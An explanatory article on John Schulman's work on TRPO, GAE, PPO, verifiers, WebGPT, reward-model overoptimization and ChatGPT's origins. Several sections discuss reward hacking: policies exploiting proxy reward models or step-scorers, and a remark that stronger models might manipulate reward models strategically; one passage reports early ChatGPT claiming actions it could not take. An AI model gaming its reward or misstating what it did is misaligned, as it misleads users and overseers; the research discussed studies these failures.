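# John Schulman's influence on RLHF and post-training

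## The algorithms: TRPO, GAE and PPO

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded OpenAI and led the team that built ChatGPT. He told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that he studied physics at Caltech, went to Berkeley for a PhD in neuroscience, and switched to machine learning and robotics after a rotation in Pieter Abbeel's lab. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before he finished the PhD, and co-led its post-training team from 2022 to 2024, according to his Stanford HAI biography. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying that he wanted to focus on AI alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He stayed about six months. Fortune (2025) reported on February 6, 2025 that he was joining a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The startup is now called Thinking Machines Lab, and Schulman was its chief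 scientist when Patel interviewed him in September 2026 for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Schulman influenced post-training mostly through three algorithms that he and his co-authors designed for simulated robots and Atari games: Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), both from Berkeley in 2015, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from OpenAI in 2017.

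### Policies, rewards and human feedback

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model acts as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each action $a$ in each state $s$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. Each action earns a numerical reward, and the goal of training is a high total reward over the whole episode.

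The total is a poor guide to any single action, because a good starting position can produce a high total whatever the policy does. RL researchers therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average total reward from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same average given that the policy takes action $a$ first. If the policy averages 5 from some state and one action leads to an average of 7, that action has an advantage of +2.

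Conversation has no built-in score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets one from human judgements, in three steps that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, sets out:

1. People write demonstrations of good answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. People compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The usual way to fit it is to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.
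3. RL trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT used PPO for this.

The last step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from the first step, frozen. The penalty is there because the reward model has only learned from certain kinds of answer, and its scores mean less and less as the policy moves away from them. A small $\beta$ lets the policy chase the score a long way; a large one keeps it close to where it started.

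People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with this recipe to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Schulman's algorithms supplied the optimizer for the RL step, but he did not invent the recipe itself. He told Manke that the first version resembling current practice came from an OpenAI paper whose first author was Paul Christiano.

### Why a plain gradient step can ruin a policy

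The simplest optimizer is the policy gradient. It runs the policy for a while, estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

A policy-gradient update makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, but its direction is reliable only for a very small change. One step in parameter space can barely alter the action probabilities while another of equal length changes them drastically, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

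In supervised learning, a bad step is usually recoverable because the dataset stays the same and the next step can correct it. An RL policy gathers its own data, so if one oversized update breaks a walking robot's gait, the next batch consists mainly of falls.

Taking several gradient steps on one batch makes more use of experience that is hard to collect, but it makes the problem worse. If an action has an estimated advantage of −2, its contribution to the objective is $-2\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which grows without limit as the action's probability goes to zero. Repeated steps therefore keep lowering that probability on the basis of a single noisy estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that reusing a batch like this often led to destructively large updates.

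### TRPO: a limit on how far the policy moves

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from an exact identity. A new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's, plus the old policy's advantages summed over the states and actions that the new policy will encounter. Nobody knows those states before running the new policy. TRPO therefore substitutes the states that the old policy visited, which gives a surrogate objective:

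$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)}\, \hat{A}(s,a)\right]$$

The fraction, called the probability ratio, is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. The surrogate has the same slope as the true objective at the old policy (up to a constant scale), so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true objective.

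How small is small enough? Kakade and Langford had answered this in 2002 for one awkward class of policies, mixtures of an old policy and a new one. The main theorem of the TRPO paper extends their result to any stochastic policy. If $\eta$ is the true expected reward and $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the surrogate added to the old policy's reward, then

$$\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \ge L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

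where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse.

The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which permits only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit, maximizing the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$, which they set to 0.01 in the robot experiments. The proof does not cover this version, which uses the average divergence instead of the maximum and treats estimated advantages as exact. They therefore claimed only that TRPO "tends to" improve monotonically.

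Enforcing the KL limit requires knowing how the KL divergence curves as each pair of parameters changes. This second-order information forms a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which would be about 1.1 billion entries for the paper's 33,500-parameter Atari network. TRPO avoids storing the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a full gradient, and an update needs around ten of them, so a naive implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on these products. Estimating the curvature from a tenth of the data reduces the extra computation to roughly that of one more gradient. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds, because some steps were catastrophic without it.

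So the computation was manageable, at least for small networks. The later PPO paper criticizes TRPO more for its complexity and its incompatibility with dropout (random noise inside the network) and with networks that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate.

TRPO's 2015 results were good for their time. It trained policies of 364 to 8,206 parameters to move a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker. The natural policy gradient, a similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a hard limit, never got the hopper or walker to move forward. On Atari, the better of TRPO's two variants beat deep Q-learning on four of seven games, but a method based on tree search scored higher than TRPO on all seven. Each TRPO score came from a single run.

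### GAE: estimating the advantage

TRPO still needs an advantage for every action, and the true one is unknown. The obvious estimate, the total reward that followed minus the average, is right on average but very noisy, since it includes the luck of every later action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reduce the noise with a value function $V$, a network that learns to predict the reward still to come. The building block is the temporal-difference error:

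$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 5, the action earns a reward of 1, and the prediction for the next state is 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the error is $1 + 5.94 - 5 = 1.94$, so things went better than predicted. GAE adds up these errors from the current step onward, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

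At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the first error, so it has little noise but is biased by any inaccuracies in $V$. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted reward minus $V(s_t)$. This has high variance, but inaccuracies in $V$ add no bias. Values in between trade bias against variance. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 biases the result even when the value function is perfect, while setting $\lambda$ below 1 does so only to the extent that the value function is wrong. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, errors more than about 17 steps ahead have little influence. With $\gamma$ alone, the corresponding horizon is 100 steps.

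With GAE and TRPO, a simulated 3D biped learned a stable running gait from 5.8 days of simulated experience. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best in the experiments, though $\lambda = 0.96$ was about as good as $\lambda = 1$ for getting up off the floor. Schulman and his colleagues credit the GAE formula to work from 1998 and 2009. They added an analysis that let others use it with a wider range of algorithms, and they showed that it worked with neural networks on hard control problems.

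### PPO: the clip

PPO keeps TRPO's probability ratio, here $r_t(\theta)$, and drops the constraint. It limits the update through the objective itself:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in TRPO's bound.) With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the preferred value in the paper, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

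Say an update has made an action half again as likely, so the ratio is 1.5. If the advantage is +2, the objective is min(3.0, 2.4) = 2.4. The clipped term is the smaller one, and since it stays at 2.4 whatever the ratio does next, the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is −2, the objective is min(−3.0, −2.4) = −3.0. Now the unclipped term is the smaller, and its gradient remains. Ratios below the range behave as the mirror image:

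| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | remains |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | remains |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

Because of this asymmetry, a policy gains nothing by moving further in a direction that already looks good, but it can always undo a move in the wrong direction. For example, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a good action that has become 50% more likely, but it still pushes down the probability of a bad action that has become 50% more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network.

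This limit lets PPO make several passes over one batch, using ordinary gradient steps, before it collects new data. In practice, PPO trains the value function alongside the policy and uses GAE to estimate advantages. Schulman and colleagues say that an ordinary policy-gradient program can be converted to PPO by changing a few lines of code.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the clip with its alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With no clip and no penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The clip averaged 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, against 0.74 for the best version with a KL penalty, but only 0.70 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than ACER, a more complicated algorithm that reuses old experience. PPO had the highest average reward over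 the whole of training in 30 games and ACER in 18. But ACER more often finished ahead, with the highest average over the last 100 episodes in 28 games, against 19 for PPO.

### When the action is a token

The formulas carry over to language models with little change. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes removing the clip, still defines PPO by the 2017 objective with GAE for the advantages. The state becomes the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. A token whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 after the same preceding text has a ratio of 1.5. Because the limit is relative, a token at 0.001 reaches the upper limit of 1.2 at 0.0012, and a token that starts above 0.83 can never reach it.

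The policy is now under two separate restraints. The clip limits how far it moves from the version that generated the current batch, a few gradient steps earlier, and this reference point resets with every batch. The $\beta$ term of the RLHF objective penalizes divergence from the frozen reference model throughout training. Without that penalty, a policy could stay within the clip range at every update and still end up very far from the reference model after a thousand updates.

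The reward model scores only the finished answer, so every token before the last gets no reward, apart from the KL penalty, which implementations often apply to each token. The advantage estimate therefore matters a good deal. If we ignore the penalty and set $\gamma = 1$, then with $\lambda = 1$ each token's advantage is the final score minus the value function's prediction just before that token. If the answer scores 0.9 and the prediction was 0.6, the token's advantage is +0.3 whether or not it contributed to the score. With $\lambda = 0$, only the last token's advantage includes the reward directly, and an earlier token gets credit only for the change in prediction that it caused. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token's prediction error has a weight of only about 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so advantages near the start of a long answer depend almost entirely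 on the value function. The value function is usually another large network that developers have to train and keep in memory. GRPO, a later variant of PPO, does without it.

TRPO's curvature calculation would also be possible in principle, using the KL divergence between next-token distributions. But each update would need extra passes through a model with billions of parameters, plus the line search. PPO needs only the gradients that language-model developers already compute.

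### How much of the gain belongs to the clip

The usual story is that clipping made PPO better than TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested that story and found it mostly wrong, at least for simulated robots. They went through OpenAI's standard PPO code and found nine features that the paper omitted or barely described. Among them were scaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, lowering the learning rate over time, and a particular way of setting the network's initial weights. They then trained PPO without these code-level details, TRPO with them, and PPO with the details but no clip. The scores are average rewards, with at least 80 trained agents behind each:

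| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Without the implementation details, PPO scores about the same as plain TRPO, slightly lower on Walker2d and slightly higher on the other two tasks. With the details added, TRPO nearly matches PPO on Hopper and clearly beats it on Humanoid. On every task, adding the details could change the score by more than switching algorithms could.

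The clip also doesn't strictly keep the ratios within its limit. At the start of each update all the ratios equal 1, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and its size depends on the learning rate. Once a ratio has passed the limit in the direction that improves the objective, its gradient is zero, so the clip doesn't pull it back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit during training. The average KL divergence did stay under control, but it changed differently over training in PPO with and without the implementation details, even though both versions used the same clip.

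The most plausible reading of the evidence is that the clip allows larger steps and less careful tuning, and that a well-tuned program can often do without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO without the clip as indistinguishable from the full algorithm. That fits Hopper and Humanoid but not Walker2d, where the unclipped version scored about 13% lower. The comparison also favored the unclipped version, because the experimenters searched for its best combination of details while PPO kept the standard set. On all three tasks, the search gave it a lower learning rate than either clipped version, and on Hopper the rate was a fifth of standard PPO's. That may explain the unclipped variant's score of −0.39 in the original paper, where it had to use the same learning rate as the rest.

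Later work also suggests that implementation details matter. The same survey cites a 2021 comparison of 250,000 agents, in which observation normalization, initial weights and the learning-rate schedule accounted for most of the variation. It also cites a 2022 catalogue of 37 details that researchers needed to reproduce PPO on Atari. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. This shifts Schulman's credit from the algorithm to its implementation more than it reduces it, since he co-wrote the OpenAI code that contained the details.

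The ablations tested policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, so their implications for language models are less clear. Normalizing observations has no obvious counterpart when the observation is text, and the choice of initial weights hardly matters for a policy that starts as a trained language model. Learning-rate schedules and reward scaling do carry over. So does the argument for keeping the clip as a safeguard against failed runs, which cost far more on a large model than on a simulated hopper.

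## Collaborators, teaching and the making of ChatGPT

Karl Cobbe, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao were Schulman's colleagues at OpenAI, not his doctoral students. Their joint papers from 2021 to 2023 revised PPO and then examined two questions it leaves open, where the reward comes from and how far it can be trusted. Schulman is usually listed last, a position that in machine learning normally goes to a senior researcher who advised the work, so the author lists are better evidence of his guidance than of who ran the experiments.

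### The two jobs of the old policy

PPO's clip limits how far the new policy moves from the old one that generated the batch. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that the old policy does two separate jobs. It corrects for the fact that a different policy produced the data, and it is the anchor from which the clip measures movement. The correction needs the policy that really generated the data, which they call the behavior policy. The anchor can be any recent policy, which they call the proximal policy. Their decoupled objective uses both:

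$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\min\big(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. Several updates raised that to 0.15, and the current update has raised it to 0.16. If the token has a positive advantage, ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, which is over the limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient even though the current update has hardly changed the policy. The decoupled version divides by 0.15 instead, gets a ratio of 1.07, and keeps the gradient. It then multiplies by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, because the old policy chose this token less often than a recent one would.

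Hilton and his co-authors tested this on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark by holding data in a buffer before training on it. Even slightly stale data hurt performance with the ordinary objective, whichever policy they used as the old one. With the decoupled objective, performance fell little until the data was about eight collection rounds old, which is more than 500,000 game steps.

They mainly wanted to let researchers change the batch size without retuning everything else. With smaller batches, PPO's anchor resets more often, so the policy can drift faster. They instead used a moving average of recent network weights as the anchor, and adjusted the learning rate and other settings by formula. Going from 256 parallel games to one then changed the final normalized score by only 0.052 on average.

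The result also undercuts the usual explanation of PPO, that a policy should stay close to the one that collected its data. Hilton and colleagues, including Schulman, argue that only the policy's rate of change matters. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Schulman's own 2015 TRPO paper, and suggest that constraints looked better then because they were easier to tune.

Stale data has since become a practical problem for language models. Writing thousands of long answers is slow, and in ordinary PPO the training hardware waits until they are finished. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, so the model in training may be several updates ahead of the one writing the answers. *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and the ordinary clip did worse when its data was 256 updates old. Without any clip, the model did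 well for a while and then collapsed.

Decoupling keeps the limit and moves the anchor. Its cost is an extra pass through the model at each training step to compute the anchor's probabilities. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, avoid that pass by interpolating between probabilities the system already has:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{prox}} = \tfrac{1}{m}\log \pi_{\mathrm{behav}} + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)\log \pi_\theta$$

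where $m$ is the number of training steps by which the data is out of date. The older the data, the closer the anchor sits to the current policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems in three ways:

| Method | Final score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous GRPO | 0.443 | 26.15 hours |
| Decoupled, anchor computed in full | 0.627 | 16.10 hours |
| Decoupled, anchor interpolated (A-3PO) | 0.623 | 14.54 hours |

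Most of the time saved comes from running asynchronously, and the interpolation makes training about 1.1 times faster again. The gap in scores is harder to explain, since synchronous training has no staleness to correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the three methods finished within 0.006 of one another, so the settings may have been a poor fit for the larger synchronous run. The case for decoupling is that it makes fast asynchronous training stable, and the 2021 idea has been adopted for that purpose. The documentation of verl, an open-source library for training language models with RL, includes decoupled PPO and credits Hilton's paper.

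### Verifiers for math problems

In 2021 large language models still failed at many arithmetic word problems, because one wrong step ruins everything after it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. They also proposed training a second model to recognize correct solutions:

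1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes over the 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. Train another model, the verifier, to predict those labels.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest verifier score.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier. The gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier did not help on small training sets.

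The default verifier estimates, after every token, the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. This makes it a value function, like those in the RL algorithms. It learned more slowly than a verifier that scored only whole solutions but ended up better. Cobbe and his co-authors suggest that predicting throughout makes the verifier attend to the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

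For the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to about 400, and then started to fall, apparently because a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that score very well.

Schulman is the last of twelve authors, and the paper marks the first two, Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, with an asterisk. Models quickly got better at the benchmark, GSM8K. Extrapolating from fine-tuning alone, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the A-3PO tests scored 0.79.

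### Checking each step

GSM8K's verifiers used outcome supervision, which labels each solution by its final answer alone. Some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the verifier learns to rate them as correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) addressed this with process supervision, in which people rate each step.

The researchers collected 800,000 step-level labels for solutions to MATH, a much harder set of problems, and trained a reward model on them. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. This method solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the process-supervised model beat the outcome-supervised one at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. A better reward model can choose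 from a larger pool of solutions before its errors start to matter, as they had with the GSM8K verifiers.

OpenAI also argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision may reward any route to the right answer. Safer methods often reduce performance somewhat, which researchers call an alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance instead, so OpenAI called the tax negative, at least in math.

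But the experiment used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, which is an easier test than training a policy against it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the scoring model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes replacing the learned judge with programmed checks of each step. The idea of giving feedback on steps has lasted better than the idea of relying mainly on a learned model to provide it.

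Schulman is a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but OpenAI's announcement lists him as one of seven contributors rather than one of the seven authors, who include Cobbe. He probably played a supporting role in the paper.

### WebGPT

Schulman's role is much clearer in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that researches its answers on the web. According to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), Reiichiro Nakano, Hilton, Suchir Balaji and Schulman jointly led the project, developed the code, ran all the data collection and experiments, and wrote the paper. Cobbe gave advice.

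The model issued text commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited those passages. The citations were partly for the human judges, who could check a claim against a source much more easily than research it themselves. Training used about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five."

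The best system sampled 64 answers and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% figure is the stronger evidence, because the demonstrators worked with the same tools and instructions, and a model that only imitated them should not exceed 50%.

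PPO contributed little to this. Judges preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the imitation model's only 58% of the time, whereas they preferred the best of 64 imitation-model answers to a single one 68% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-64 added little, so the final system left RL out.

The comparison somewhat favors best-of-64, because it browses and writes an answer 64 times for every question. Nakano and colleagues also note that sampling lets the model visit many more websites and judge them in hindsight, and that RL needs more tuning. They thought RL might overoptimize the reward model more easily because the comparisons used to train it came mostly from imitation and best-of-n answers. Even so, choosing among samples did better than PPO in an experiment that Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, helped run.

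### How far to trust a reward model

The GSM8K verifiers had begun to fail past 400 samples, and the WebGPT team suspected a similar failure under RL. Measuring such failures properly with human judges would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

The researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next they optimized a language model against a proxy, with PPO or by picking the best of $n$ samples, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

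They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. Starting from a gold score of zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient of the RLHF objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score improves, and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops improving.

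Take RL with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

The gold score peaks at $\beta d^* \approx 1.79$, at a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 1.35 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d \approx 12.2$, where the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score may be at its highest. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$.

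Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data helped beyond that, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for this effect. Using a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of one with 1.2 billion hardly changed where the peak occurred.

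The standard recipe for RLHF includes a KL penalty, which is meant to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at any given KL distance from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though the paper cautions that this may depend heavily on its settings.

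They also worked out the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF. Splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. In the example above, two rounds would raise 1.79 to about 3.04. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, but it does give a reason to prefer several short rounds to one long one.

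The main weakness is that the gold model is a neural network much like its proxies and may make the same mistakes. The setup also leaves out any gap between what human labelers choose and what they actually want. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The RL formula also fitted those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A more serious worry is whether the laws extend to stronger systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton said that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that the laws might break down for models that could.

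### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Schulman came to language models gradually. In May 2024 he told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him, and that he redirected his own and his team's work toward them only after GPT-3. The interview is also his fullest account of how ChatGPT came about.

ChatGPT began as a conversational successor to WebGPT, because people who ask a question usually want to ask another, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they mean. The team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon found it good at helping with code. The system included browsing at first, but the model could answer so much without it that the team gave it less emphasis. Friends and family used the assistant for a while before the public release.

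OpenAI's main RL effort at the time was on the instruction-following models it sold to developers. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the instruction-following group's methods produced the first fine-tuned versions. These were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, and for a while, Schulman said, people forgot about chat. His team kept working on chat and eventually mixed the instruction and chat datasets, hoping to get the best of both.

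He thought labelers could agree more easily about chat. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague task, and people disagree about what it requires, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Their examples and ratings were therefore more consistent, and the model had a more coherent personality and a better sense of its limits.

Early versions of the assistant would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber, neither of which they could do. The team wrote a small set of examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. Schulman recalled about 30, though he was not sure of the number. Mixed in with all the other data, they were enough to correct the problem, even for abilities that the examples never mentioned. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 needed very few examples to generalize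 broadly.

Schulman thought an outsider could have come fairly close to building ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service if GPT-3.5 had been available there. He didn't think training once on human-written answers would have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating even excellent answers that it would never have produced itself. A developer would have needed RL, which OpenAI used, or several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs. Schulman therefore considered repeated correction of the model's outputs necessary, but not PPO specifically. The overoptimization paper also recommends repeated correction, for different reasons.

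### Teaching and research advice

Schulman taught Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning course with Pieter Abbeel in 2015, while still a doctoral student, and again in 2017 with Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn. The main evidence of his mentoring at OpenAI is co-authorship. By 2019, before either turned to language models, he and Cobbe had published together on how well RL agents generalize to new game levels. Hilton joined them on the Procgen benchmark that year, and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

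In 2020 Schulman published "An Opinionated Guide to ML Research," an essay for people starting out in the field. In it he recommends choosing a goal and working backward to the methods it requires, instead of looking for small improvements to recent papers. He also advises keeping a notebook of experiments and reviewing it regularly.

His answer to Patel about what makes a good RL researcher was similar. He said the people who do well are curious about every part of the system, from the algorithms to the instructions for human labelers. They let experiments change their minds but also reason from first principles, for example by assuming that the learning algorithm works and then asking what data would be ideal to collect.

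## How RLHF and Schulman's methods spread

RLHF in its modern form began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Schulman was not an author. Paul Christiano of OpenAI was the first author, and three of the other five worked at DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but cannot easily demonstrate or score it. Researchers had already been learning rewards from human comparisons for several years, but this paper made the method work with deep networks using a few hours of human time.

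Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while an RL algorithm used the model's scores to train the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

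Christiano and his co-authors used TRPO to train the robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy-gradient method with no limit on the size of an update, to train the Atari agents. They said that any suitable RL algorithm would do, but they favored policy gradients because these cope well with a reward that keeps changing. Schulman's TRPO was therefore part of RLHF from the first paper, though other algorithms could have replaced it. He also contributed to the motivation, since the paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which he wrote in 2016 with Christiano, Dario Amodei and others.

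### From robots to text

OpenAI applied the method to language two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with the PPO implementation in OpenAI Baselines, a code library Schulman co-wrote. They kept all but a few of the default settings. The KL penalty came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on tuning sequence models.

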